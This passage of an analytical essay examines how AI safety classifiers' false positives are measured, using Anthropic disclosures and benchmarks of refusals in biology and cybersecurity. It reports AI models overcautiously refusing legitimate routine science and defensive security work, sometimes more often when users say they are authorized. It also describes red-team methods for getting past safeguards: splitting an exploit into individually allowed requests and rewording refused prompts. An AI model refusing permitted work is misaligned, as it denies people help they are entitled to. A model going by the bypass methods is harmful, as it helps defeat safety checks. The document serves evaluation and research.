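In September, however, Anthropic described the same improvement as an 85% drop in how often the safeguards fired on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on "medical or biology questions", without saying that the figure covered only elementary topics. A virologist could easily think it applied to advanced questions too.

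An 85% fall in biology fallbacks on elementary questions can differ substantially from an 85% fall in all biology fallbacks. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 fallbacks at launch came from elementary questions and 100 from researchers. An 85% reduction on the elementary questions would leave 135 of those fallbacks, while researchers would still have all 100 of theirs. The total would be 235, an overall reduction of 76.5%.

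### Classifier errors and policy blocks

If the retrained classifier still flags the nurse's question, that is a classifier error, because Anthropic's policy allows the question. The virologist has a legitimate reason for asking, but that block is a policy block, because Anthropic restricts that kind of request on purpose.

Both blocks are false positives, since both requests are benign. But developers often use the term only for classifier errors. In the system card, for example, Anthropic defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block." By that definition, a classifier intended to block questions about viruses could block every such question from virologists and still have a false-positive rate of zero.

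Better training data can reduce classifier errors, but a more accurate classifier might block the virologist even more reliably. To help the virologist, Anthropic would have to change the policy or grant access through a verification program.

Anthropic has published enough detail about its cyber policy to show which blocks are which. After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic listed four categories of use and explained how the model's classifiers should treat them:

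| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, writing malware, evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
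| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, responding to a break-in, analysing malware | Allow |

Under this scheme, blocking a penetration tester is a policy block, while blocking a programmer who wants to fix a bug is a classifier error. Even the prohibited category includes some legitimate work, because defenders regularly practise techniques such as evading detection. Anthropic prohibits these techniques anyway because of their potential for harm.

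Blocks on low-risk dual-use requests are harder to categorize. Anthropic says it would prefer to allow many of the benign uses in the safety margin, so blocking them is best counted as classifier error. But the company chose the margin knowing it would produce these errors, so an audit should probably report them separately. Anthropic could remove some of these blocks immediately by narrowing the margin, though it would then miss more attacks, or over time by building a classifier that needs a smaller margin.

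### Two descriptions of the 60%

Anthropic changed both its cyber policy and its classifier with Fable 5.1. The model may now look for vulnerabilities in source code, which programmers write, but still not in compiled programs, which computers run. Anthropic keeps this restriction because it considers searching compiled programs more common among attackers, who often don't have the source code.

Anthropic says in the launch announcement that the new cyber safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, and elsewhere in it that Claude Code users can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. False positives involve only benign requests, but interventions also include correct flags on harmful ones. The number of interventions per session also depends on what people do in their sessions and how long those sessions last.

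Neither figure shows how much the classifier itself improved. In its announcement, Anthropic attributes part of the fall to the new permission to look for vulnerabilities but doesn't say how much. The invented figures below show why this matters. Suppose all the requests are benign and people do the same work before and after the change.

| Interventions per 1,000 sessions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
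| Looking for vulnerabilities in source code | 50 | 0 |
| Debugging and other work the policy always allowed | 30 | 20 |
| Penetration testing and exploit development | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 40 |

The total falls by 60%, but errors on work that the policy always allowed fall by only a third. Penetration testers see no improvement. Professional vulnerability researchers gain a great deal, mostly because Anthropic changed its policy on their work.

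The choice of baseline may also make the improvement look larger. Anthropic compares Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which probably means the stricter classifier introduced in July. If so, part of the 60% reverses July's increase in false positives, but not all of it, because the system card says Fable 5.1 also produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch.

There is some direct evidence that the classifier improved. Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models and used a language model to select sessions that were purely defensive, such as patching known flaws or responding to a break-in. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5. The policy already allowed such work, so the classifier was making fewer errors. Fable 5.1 still blocked more of the sessions than Opus 5 did. Anthropic attributes this to the wider safety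 margin it chose for Fable 5.1 because of the model's stronger cyber abilities.

### How small professions disappear from overall rates

Developers also report how often their safeguards refuse requests across all traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the figures given earlier for the company's 2025 and 2026 systems, 0.38 percentage points and 0.05%, and calls the change an 87% drop.

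The comparison is rough because the 2026 figure covers a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the 2025 figure reflects only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Even if Sharma and colleagues had known each user's profession, 19 refusals would have been far too few to compare professions.

A month of traffic gives a much more precise average, but that average can still hide a high false-positive rate in a small profession. If a profession sends a share *s* of all harmless traffic and the classifier flags a share *r* of its requests, the profession adds *s* × *r* to the overall false-positive rate. Suppose a profession sends 0.02% of harmless traffic, or 2,000 of every 10 million requests. If the classifier went from flagging none of those requests to flagging all of them, the overall rate would rise by 0.02 percentage points, for instance from 0.05% to 0.07%. The profession's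 members could no longer use the model, but the developer could still truthfully say that the system flagged fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests.

The same formula gives the highest false-positive rate a profession could have when the overall rate is 0.05%:

| Profession's share of harmless traffic | Highest possible false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
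| 0.05% or less | 100% |

An overall false positive rate of 0.05% means that wrongful blocks are rare for a profession that sends a large share of Claude's requests, as software engineering probably does. But a profession that sends less than one in 2,000 of all requests could have every one of them wrongly blocked without pushing the overall rate above 0.05%.

Blocking can also shrink a profession's share of traffic. A virologist who gives up on Fable 5 after a week of fallbacks no longer adds false positives, so the overall false positive rate may fall partly because the people the classifier wrongly flagged most often have left. To detect this, a developer would have to run the classifier on requests from people still using other models, as Anthropic did in its test of defensive coding.

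Fable 5's launch figure used yet another unit: according to Anthropic, its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% figure, because a session can contain many exchanges. If a session had 50 exchanges, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a flag, about 4.9% of sessions would have at least one flag. Real flags are likely to cluster in the sessions of people who work on sensitive subjects, so the same users, flagged day after day, could also account for most of the 5%.

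### What the figures say about missed attacks

A fall in false positives is easier to judge alongside the change in missed attacks, because a developer can always reduce false positives by raising the classifier's threshold. In its August announcement, Anthropic gave no rate of missed detections for the new biology classifier, but said it had verified that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research. The September announcement has no such rate for the cyber safeguards, and neither announcement includes error rates by profession.

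In the system card, Anthropic also reports cybersecurity tests of recall, the share of harmful examples flagged. Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" the test, meaning that they reach the top of its scale. In another test, an automated attacker could call the model up to 400 times and change its approach after each block. Fable 5.1 was about as resistant as Fable 5. Together with the results on defensive coding, these findings suggest that Anthropic reduced cyber false positives without letting many more attacks through.

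However, a test on which two classifiers both score near the top can't reveal a small difference between them. Testing individual examples also misses attacks that people assemble from harmless-looking parts. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to test the safeguards, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on publicly documented vulnerabilities. It never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. In 10 of them, the testers had divided the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually, so a classifier could judge each one correctly without stopping an attacker.

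Anthropic's cyber results also show block rates by type of task, such as finding vulnerabilities in source code and in compiled programs. This breakdown is useful, but most people's jobs combine several tasks. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of requests to analyse logs and every request to develop an exploit. An incident responder who spends 90% of her requests on logs and 10% on recreating the intruder's exploit would have 10.9% of her requests flagged, while a colleague who only analyses logs would have 1% flagged. To calculate either person's rate, an auditor would need to know how often the classifier flags each task and how that person's requests are divided among the tasks.

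## Which legitimate tasks are refused most often

Outside researchers have begun to measure how often AI systems refuse particular tasks. In biology, their estimates of the share of legitimate requests that models refuse range from almost none to most, sometimes for the same model, largely because they tested different kinds of work. None of the three biology benchmarks below covers Fable 5, so they can't show the effect of Anthropic's August rewrite of its rules.

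### Routine tasks and hidden threats

*BioSecBench-Refusal* comes from LatchBio and its partner American Wetware. LatchBio sells software for biology research, so it has a commercial interest in models that refuse less of its customers' work.

Fourteen experts wrote the benchmark's 107 tasks. They adapted 61 "Routine" tasks from published research. In one, the model must design short proteins that stick to a cobra toxin, as someone developing an antivenom might. The other 46 tasks, called "Red-Team", are fictional and hide a hazard in the data. In one, a user asks for help producing a protein, and the model can learn that it is a toxin only by examining the attached file.

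The researchers tested 16 configurations, each pairing a Claude, GPT, Grok or Gemini model with a harness, the software that lets a model open files and run tools. Each configuration attempted every task three times. Refusal rates ran from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks. Claude Opus models had the highest refusal rates on both. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than hidden threats. If each routine refusal counts as a false positive, those configurations have a negative Youden's J, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

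The benchmark paper doesn't quite count refusals of routine tasks as false positives. It says that an ideal model might refuse some of these tasks, and that they measure how strict a safeguard is. But scientific journals have already published the methods involved, so a model that refuses the tasks applies a stricter standard than the journals did.

Most refusals came from the providers' filters. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined another 4%, or about 7% of the tasks that reached it.

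In a second experiment, the researchers asked the models to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it. They hoped that models with room to reason would find more of the hidden threats, and GPT-5.5 and Grok did catch more, rising from 13% of red-team tasks to between 14.5% and 19.6%. But in one harness GPT-5.5 also rejected 20% of the routine tasks, in addition to the 40% that the filter blocked. On these figures, asking GPT-5.5 to look for danger increased wrongful refusals more than it increased caught threats. The comparison is slightly biased against the model, because rejecting a threat counted only if the model also named a matching risk. The filters also blocked so many tasks that the researchers had few of the models' own decisions to study.

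The experts also rated each task by biosafety level, the standard scale of laboratory containment, which runs from 1 for mostly harmless microbes to 4 for viruses such as Ebola. The gap between routine and red-team refusals widened from level 1 to level 3, and there were too few level 4 tasks to judge. The gap could have widened because more routine tasks were refused or because fewer red-team tasks were. If refusals of routine tasks rose, people who study level 3 pathogens such as tuberculosis are among the most likely to have legitimate work refused.

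The results may already be out of date for some models. LatchBio later called Grok 4.6 the best model it had tested on the benchmark, but it ranked models by a weighted sum of threats refused and routine tasks completed. A model can raise that sum without refusing fewer legitimate tasks.

### Is it the wording?

The benchmark paper attributes the refusals to a single trigger, which it calls "surface text". Routine tasks are full of words such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion". The paper's main evidence is that configurations that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more red-team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship).

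Differences in overall strictness between providers would produce the same correlation. If three providers refused 10%, 40% and 70% of routine tasks and 5%, 35% and 65% of red-team tasks, the correlation would be exactly 1, but it would show only that some providers refuse more of everything. It would be just as high whether the filters responded to the organism involved or to the kind of task. Half of the 16 configurations used Anthropic models behind one company's filter, so there are fewer than 16 independent cases.

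The experts wrote the red-team tasks to avoid obvious warning words and put the danger in attached data, so a filter that checked only the request had little chance of catching them. Comparing results on the two sets of tasks therefore gives good evidence that filters miss hazards hidden in data files, but much weaker evidence that particular words cause the refusals of routine work.

*RefusalBench*, also from a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, used a better-controlled test. It has 47 sets of three requests for help with the same protein research task, and only the target protein changes within each set. The first is an ordinary human protein, the second comes from a dangerous pathogen, and the third is a toxin or comes from an organism under the tightest controls. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of requests about human proteins, 91.9% of those about the pathogens and all of those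 in the most dangerous group. The target clearly affects how often the model refuses, but changing it changes both the wording and the biology, so this result alone can't separate their effects.

The requests about human proteins are more informative, because none of them involves a pathogen. Four Claude models (Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) refused them at very different rates, depending on the task:

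| Task, all on human proteins | Refused by the Claude models |
|---|---|
| Predicting a protein's structure | 10.1% |
| Planning a laboratory protocol | 25.0% |
| Writing analysis scripts | 27.0% |
| Designing a protein that binds to a target | 33.9% |
| Designing a new protein from scratch | 39.2% |
| Designing a protein's sequence | 48.3% |
| Designing an enzyme | 83.6% |
| Making a protein more stable | 100.0% |

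A filter that looked only for pathogen names would have let all of these requests through. The kind of task also mattered when the protein came from a dangerous pathogen. The Claude models then refused every request in seven of the eight kinds of task, but only 35% of requests to write scripts.

At Anthropic, refusals depend on the kind of task as well as the organism. *RefusalBench* finds this pattern consistent with a policy that is stricter when an answer could more directly be used for harm. It also acknowledges that the filter might be responding to words typical of design work, a possibility the researchers didn't test by rephrasing the prompts. The exact ranking is also uncertain because each row of the table covers only three to nine different prompts.

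The ranking doesn't hold for other providers. Across all three kinds of target, GPT-5.5 refused 97% of requests for scripts and 57% of requests to predict structures. Opus 4.5 refused just under half of the script requests. A bioinformatician, who routinely writes such scripts, would get far more help from Opus 4.5 than from GPT-5.5. An audit of one company's filter is therefore weak evidence of which profession another company blocks most.

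Refusal rates can also change between versions of the same model. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused about a third of the human-protein requests, while Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. *RefusalBench* calls this a regression because refusals in the most dangerous group stayed at 100%. But the earlier versions had already refused everything in that group, so the benchmark couldn't show an improvement there, and it would miss other gains, such as Opus 4.7 being harder to trick, which it might be. Even so, protein designers clearly face more refusals. Grok 4.20 refused 3.0% of the human-protein requests and 81.7% of the most dangerous group, which suggests that a provider can separate the two much better if it accepts letting more of the dangerous requests through.

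### What open classifiers flag

Outsiders usually can't tell which part of a commercial system blocked a request. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* avoids this problem by testing six classifiers that anyone can download and run in isolation. LatchBio took 40 routine and 33 red-team tasks from its benchmark and pasted the contents of the data files into the task text, so that this time the classifiers' input included the hazard.

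Meta's Llama Guard 4 refused 22 of the 40 legitimate tasks and caught 25 of the 33 threats. The other classifiers generally refused fewer legitimate tasks but also caught far fewer threats. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for instance, refused 11 legitimate tasks and caught only 8 threats, which is slightly worse than flagging tasks at random.

Mistral's Shieldstral did worse still, with an AUC of 0.41. It usually scored a randomly chosen legitimate task as more dangerous than a randomly chosen threat. At its strictest threshold, it refused more than half of the legitimate work and caught 24% of the threats.

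Five of the six classifiers refused each of these legitimate tasks:

- building a genetic toolkit for *Salmonella*
- designing a gene drive against malaria, which spreads a genetic change through wild mosquitoes
- making a DNA clone for a mouse model of multiple sclerosis
- studying how a meningitis virus binds to its target

Four also refused a diagnostic test for Ebola. LatchBio suspects that the classifiers associate the disease names with danger. That is plausible, but LatchBio didn't test it directly by rerunning the tasks with harmless names.

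The categories the classifiers assigned suggest that their decisions had little to do with the science. One labelled the malaria project "Sexual Content". Llama Guard 4 applied its weapons category 34 times to legitimate research and only three times to real threats. It flagged most of the threats it caught as "Code Interpreter Abuse", probably because the requests contained scripts or sequence files. If so, part of its 76% success rate comes from flagging material that bioinformaticians paste into chatbots every day.

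The test included only 40 legitimate tasks, so Llama Guard 4's true refusal rate on such work could be anywhere from about 40% to 69%. The classifiers tested are general-purpose ones, not those that protect Claude or ChatGPT, and only Llama Guard 4's categories explicitly mention biological weapons. But a university that runs an open model on its own computers might well use one of these classifiers, and its biologists would then face these errors.

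### Questions that only some people may ask

The biosecurity organization SecureBio reports far fewer wrongful refusals. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe its benchmark of 542 prompts, which 15 experts with PhDs wrote by hand. They divided the prompts into three sets, and for one of them the right response depends on who is asking:

| Set | Prompts | Example | General public | Verified researchers |
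|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders | Refuse | Refuse |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Revising a project proposal that a biosafety committee has flagged | Refuse | Answer |
| Related Biology | 144 | Telling antibodies from a vaccine apart from those from an infection | Answer | Answer |

The benchmark scores every model by the rules for the general public. A model that refuses all 149 dual-use prompts therefore gets full marks, even though every one of those refusals would be a false positive for a verified virologist. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives separate refusal rates for the two restricted sets, 62.9% for the catastrophe prompts and 67.3% for the dual-use research prompts. Under the rules for verified researchers, the dual-use rate means about 100 wrongful refusals, and Beam refused legitimate research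 slightly more often than it refused help with catastrophes.

Marshall and colleagues ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models. Refusal rates for the two restricted sets combined ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts. The main exceptions were Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models, with Sonnet 4.6 refusing 23.7% and Opus 4.7 refusing 21.3%.

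SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that most general-access models don't have a problem with refusing legitimate science. It adds that the overcautious models mostly refused questions close to dangerous topics, not questions about plainly benign biology. (Several AI companies helped pay for the benchmark's development, though Marshall and colleagues say that funders had no role in its design or analysis.)

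The breakdown by topic supports the second claim only in part. The benign set covers 24 topics with six prompts each, and ten of the topics sit close to the boundary on purpose. The figures below count prompts that a model refused in at least seven of ten attempts:

| | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the boundary (60 prompts) | 23 refused (38%) | 21 refused (35%) |
| Ordinary biology (84 prompts) | 10 refused (12%) | 7 refused (8%) |

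Questions near the boundary were three to four times as likely to be wrongly refused as ordinary biology questions. But ordinary biology accounted for 30% of Sonnet 4.6's wrongful refusals and a quarter of Opus 4.7's. Among ordinary subjects, protein engineering was the worst affected for Sonnet 4.6 and tied for worst for Opus 4.7. *RefusalBench* also found high refusal rates for protein design.

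Both models refused most prompts about the evolution of pathogens, one of the boundary topics. Sonnet 4.6 refused five of the six and Opus 4.7 refused four. Each model also refused three of the six prompts about biosafety and biosecurity, which people study to prevent accidents and misuse. Six prompts are too few to rank topics reliably, since three refusals out of six are consistent with a true refusal rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

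Anthropic's models refused both conceptual and practical questions more often than other developers' models did. This could extend the burden beyond laboratory workers to teachers and historians, who want to explain or discuss a pathogen without growing it.

GPT-5.5's refusal rate depends heavily on the kind of request. It answered about 98% or more of *BioTIER*'s benign prompts, but it refused 57.9% of the *RefusalBench* requests about human proteins, and the filter and model together refused 44% of LatchBio's routine tasks. Many of *BioTIER*'s benign prompts are short questions about concepts, while the other two benchmarks ask for a design, a script or an analysis. SecureBio's reassuring conclusion therefore holds for answering questions but not for doing research. A protein designer might find GPT-5.5 close to useless even if a lecturer preparing a class could use it for months without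 a refusal.

Providers also change their safeguards without releasing a new model. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models in July, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of restricted prompts, up from 45.5% in May, while GPT-5.5 refused 52.3%, down from 67.2%. The rate at which each of the four models answered benign prompts changed by no more than about two percentage points. Marshall and colleagues take Gemini's result as evidence that a provider can improve safety without making its model much less useful. That seems right for students and teachers, but Gemini's refusals rose across both restricted sets, including for some of the dual-use research that Marshall and colleagues want verified researchers to have access to.

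### Defenders who sound like attackers

The most detailed breakdown of cybersecurity refusals comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026). It analysed 2,390 requests that students sent to AI models during the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. The paper counted every refusal as wrongful because the students were defending systems in an authorized event.

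The students used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024, which refused 19.5%, 10.2% and 6.6% of requests respectively. The models predate the cyber classifiers on Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, so the rates are a poor guide to what those models block. The order of the tasks may have lasted longer than the rates:

| Defensive task | Labelled as refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a computer's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
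| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Even that order is uncertain because the researchers used a program that counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of a list of phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful explanation of a piece of malware could easily contain either.

Three of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand and found refusals in 35% of them, while the program flagged 50% as refusals. The labels matched for 80% of the responses, so 35 of the 100 responses the program flagged weren't refusals in the researchers' judgement. Campbell and colleagues accept that their rates are upper limits but think the patterns hold. The comparison between tasks seems less reliable than they suggest, because helpful answers about malware probably contain the listed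 phrases more often than helpful answers about logs do.

Requests containing one of 11 attack-related terms, such as "exploit" or "payload", were refused 30.5% of the time, against 11.2% for the rest. But few requests contained these terms. The published percentages imply about 118 such requests, which account for about 36 of the 291 refusals, so nearly nine in ten refusals involved none of the terms.

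Further analysis by the same team also suggests that single words weren't the main trigger for refusals. They trained one program to predict refusals from the listed terms and any mention of authorization, and it did little better than chance (AUC 0.57). Another, which used a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning, reached 0.83. The models seem to have refused requests that resembled attacks in overall subject matter, whether or not they contained a suspicious word. Biology filters may work the same way, in which case a virologist couldn't avoid refusals just by choosing milder terms.

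### When saying "I'm authorized" backfires

In the competition, requests that mentioned authorization, for example by saying that the user was on the "blue team" (the defending side), were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for other requests. This may be because students mentioned authorization more often when asking for something that sounded dangerous.

To test whether references to authorization made refusals more likely, Campbell and colleagues had a language model remove them and sent the requests again. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. In one case, a student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application in the network, as practice for a competition team. Llama 3.3 refused, but it helped with the same task when the request was reworded to call the competition a "challenge" and mention improving skills.

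This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Campbell and colleagues describe rewriting the requests that the models had refused. If they rewrote only those, the refusal rate could only fall, and some of the drop would have happened by chance, because models don't always give the same answer twice. Resending the original requests unchanged would have shown how much of the drop was due to chance.

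The study's most dramatic figure is even weaker evidence. Half of the requests that contained both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorization were refused, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests.

If models do refuse more often when users say they are security researchers, Campbell and colleagues suggest, they may have learned to associate the claim with jailbreaks, since attackers often make it falsely. A model has good reason to ignore a claim it can't verify. Refusing more often because of the claim is harder to defend, as it penalizes honest users who explain themselves, while attackers can learn to leave the claim out.

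### From professions to people

Users' accounts fit these results, though they can't show how common the problem is. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who helped create *BioSecBench-Refusal*, on using the leading models for bioengineering in May 2026, before Fable 5 came out: "my daily experience is one of frustration." *RefusalBench* reports that within a single week, its researchers got useful answers from one provider and flat refusals from another for the same prompts, on tasks their field considers routine. Both complaints come from people who cared enough about refusals to help build a benchmark, so they may not be typical. Some Fable 5 users also had sessions stop partway through benign work, but nobody knows how many.

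The harm a refusal does also depends on whether the user can switch to another model. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of *BioTIER*'s 398 restricted prompts, although Marshall and colleagues didn't check whether its answers were correct. An attacker can switch to such a model in minutes, but a hospital virologist whose employer has approved only one provider can't. A benchmark would show the same refusal rate for that virologist and for a university colleague who is free to switch.

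The benchmarks can't detect differences in refusal rates within a profession either, because they sort errors by task. They show that pathogen researchers, protein designers and probably malware analysts are at risk of being refused, but not which of them the safeguards block. The test prompts didn't vary who appeared to be asking, and *BioTIER* hasn't yet tested languages other than English. Suppose a filter blocks 10% of requests from virologists who write fluent English and 50% of the same requests from those who don't. A benchmark built from the first group's prompts would give a rate of 10% for the whole profession.

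Campbell and colleagues had data from real users and calculated a refusal rate for each student team. They used these rates to look for a link with the teams' competition scores, not to find out why a safeguard might refuse one team more often than another.

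## Deciding which blocks are errors and which groups to compare

Campbell and colleagues knew that their students were authorized defenders, but a developer auditing its own traffic rarely knows whether a blocked user had a legitimate purpose. It has a list of blocked requests, often with little more than an email address to identify each sender, and must use that to decide which blocks were mistakes and which users to compare.

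### Three standards for a correct block

Consider again the virologist's question about viral surface proteins. Suppose a vaccine researcher and an attacker both send it, and the classifier blocks both. Whether either block is an error depends on the standard:

| Standard | Block of the vaccine researcher | Block of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's policy | Correct, because Anthropic restricts virology on Fable 5.1 | Correct |
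| A panel of experts who read the request | Correct or an error, depending on the panel | Necessarily the same label, because the words are the same |
| The user's real purpose | Error | Correct |

How an audit defines an error can change its result more than a year of work on the classifier would. Suppose vaccine researchers send 1,000 requests, all for honest reasons. The policy restricts 300 of them and allows 700. The classifier blocks all 300, plus 14 of the 700 by mistake. A panel of experts thinks the policy is too strict and would have allowed 200 of the 300.

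| Standard | Requests that count as benign | Benign requests blocked | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 700 | 14 | 2% |
| Expert panel | 900 | 214 | 24% |
| Real purpose | 1,000 | 314 | 31% |

The 2% shows how well the engineers carried out the policy, and the 31% shows what the researchers put up with.

**Policy** is the easiest standard to apply, since an auditor can work from the text without guessing at motives. But the developer writes the policy and so decides what counts as its own mistake. The same block can also be an error on one model and correct on another from the same company. Anthropic's older models let through a good deal of toxin research by design, while Fable 5.1 sends toxicology to a weaker model. Outsiders often can't apply the standard, because refusals seldom include the rule behind them. The judges in *RefusalBench* put 99.8% of Anthropic's outright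 refusals under one generic reason, "safety policy".

**Expert panels** can question the policy itself, but experts don't all agree on what should be blocked. The *BioSecBench-Refusal* paper argues that a test of biosecurity refusals "has no single correct answer", because the acceptable risk depends on people's values and on whom the system serves.

Benchmarks label similar requests differently. The routine tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal* include one about proteins that bind a cobra toxin. *RefusalBench* includes a request for a protein that binds a toxin from the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. Such a protein could also be a step towards a treatment, but the benchmark puts the request in its most dangerous group and gives models a better score for refusing it. The labels differ because *RefusalBench* uses fixed rules instead of a panel. It sorts prompts by official lists, such as the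 US government's list of regulated pathogens and toxins, and by a database's "toxin" keyword. Anyone can reproduce those labels, but they depend only on the target, so a request to neutralize a toxin gets the same label as a request to make it stronger.

Labeling by expert panel can leave out disputed prompts. Marshall and colleagues, whose labels for some prompts depend on who is asking, put every prompt through three rounds of expert review and kept only those on which the reviewers agreed. This produces clean labels, but an audit of real traffic can't discard the requests that experts disagree about, which classifiers probably get wrong most often.

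Experts also make mistakes when labeling requests, and even random mistakes can create a false gap between groups. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that random label errors raise a system's measured error rate even if its real performance hasn't changed. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of benign requests and 90% of harmful ones in both groups. Group A sends 1,000 benign requests and 100 harmful ones, while group B sends 1,000 benign requests and no harmful ones. If the experts mislabel one request in ten at random, the measured false-positive rate will be about 2% for group A and 1% for group B. Group A's extra false positives are harmful requests that the classifier correctly flagged but the experts labeled benign.

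Publishing the experts' methods would help readers judge such results. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, recommends that makers of medical datasets state who chose the labels, how they produced them, and where they relied on individual discretion or on a proxy for what they wanted to measure. The same advice makes sense here, because a panel of vaccine developers might well label a request differently from a panel of biosecurity specialists.

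**Real purpose** is closest to what a blocked scientist means by an error, but it is very hard to establish. It can vary even for the same person. An extortionist described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also claimed to have collected bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of security flaws, from two of the companies they had broken into. Scientists also don't always know what their work is for. The same document describes Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science and so could have honestly given an auditor the wrong label.

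### Five cases in which nobody established the purpose

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes five investigations of biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic could read many of the conversations, and it banned the accounts involved. The people behind the research were working scientists, and the company writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

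| Research | Possible benefit | What the classifier did |
|---|---|---|
| A grant application to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity | Better vaccines and treatments | Blocked the requests |
| Planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Earlier recognition of dangerous natural strains | Blocked such work on stronger models, leaving the researcher with Anthropic's weakest ones |
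| A grant application on how the viruses related to smallpox disable immune defences | Weakened viruses | Did not block it |
| An atlas of venom molecules and software for optimizing them | Painkillers and antidepressants | Let most of it through by design |
| Redesigning several toxins for a national research program | Mostly medical, as the researcher described it | Let most of it through by design |

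A ban does not show that an account belonged to an attacker or that the classifier should have blocked its requests. Anthropic attributes the bans in both toxin cases to its rules on where people may use Claude, not to a finding that the research was harmful. An auditor who used the bans as labels would record the venom project as an attack that the classifier missed. Under Anthropic's policy, letting the project through was correct, because the classifier on those models exists to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, and this was specialist work on new compounds. If the researcher really wanted painkillers, it was also correct by the purpose standard.

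The chikungunya case shows the opposite difficulty, because the block was plainly correct under the policy but might have been an error by the purpose standard. Anthropic itself says that similar research could lead to better vaccines. A panel could reasonably prohibit the work whatever its purpose, because the modified virus would be dangerous even if everyone in the laboratory meant well. That is a good argument for the block, but it isn't evidence about the scientists' aims.

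According to Anthropic, the users in these cases also hid their locations and got around its controls. This is weaker evidence of purpose than it seems, because a scientist in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude can't use it openly even to study crop diseases. Hiding one's location mainly shows a willingness to break the access rules. The researcher on the national toxin program also asked Claude to keep toxin descriptions vague in progress reports, which is harder to explain but could have been an attempt to protect unpublished results.

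Press accounts gave slightly different impressions of how much Anthropic knew. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that the company "can't" assert an intent to harm, as though it had tried to find out and failed. In its own statement, Anthropic only declined to make the accusation. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that Anthropic withheld names and countries partly because it was unsure of the researchers' aims. Anthropic said it withheld them because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. None of these accounts gives an auditor grounds to label the five cases as attacks by intent or to clear them.

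Anthropic cites the chikungunya project's planned location, a military research institute, as one reason to think the work was less innocent. Considering location is sensible in an investigation, but it makes an audit comparing military and civilian institutions circular. Suppose military institutes and hospitals each send 100 identical, ambiguous requests, and the classifier blocks 50 from each group. If investigators label ambiguous requests harmful when they come from a military institute and benign when they come from a hospital, the audit will find 50 wrongful blocks at hospitals and none at military institutes, even though the classifier treated both groups the same.

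Affiliation is also a poor label in practice. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with the institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, which may justify a closer look at such accounts. But the search covered only those institutions, so it can't show whether similar work is less common elsewhere.

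### The selective-labels problem

Many studies of decisions face what Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named the selective-labels problem in 2017, in which the decision under study determines which outcomes anyone can observe. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, illustrates it with his own work for a company that made small loans. When a loan officer approved an application, the company later learned whether the borrower repaid, but when the officer rejected one, there was no loan to learn from. The company could therefore check cases in which an AI system would have been stricter than its officers, but not those in which the system would have lent to someone the officers had rejected.

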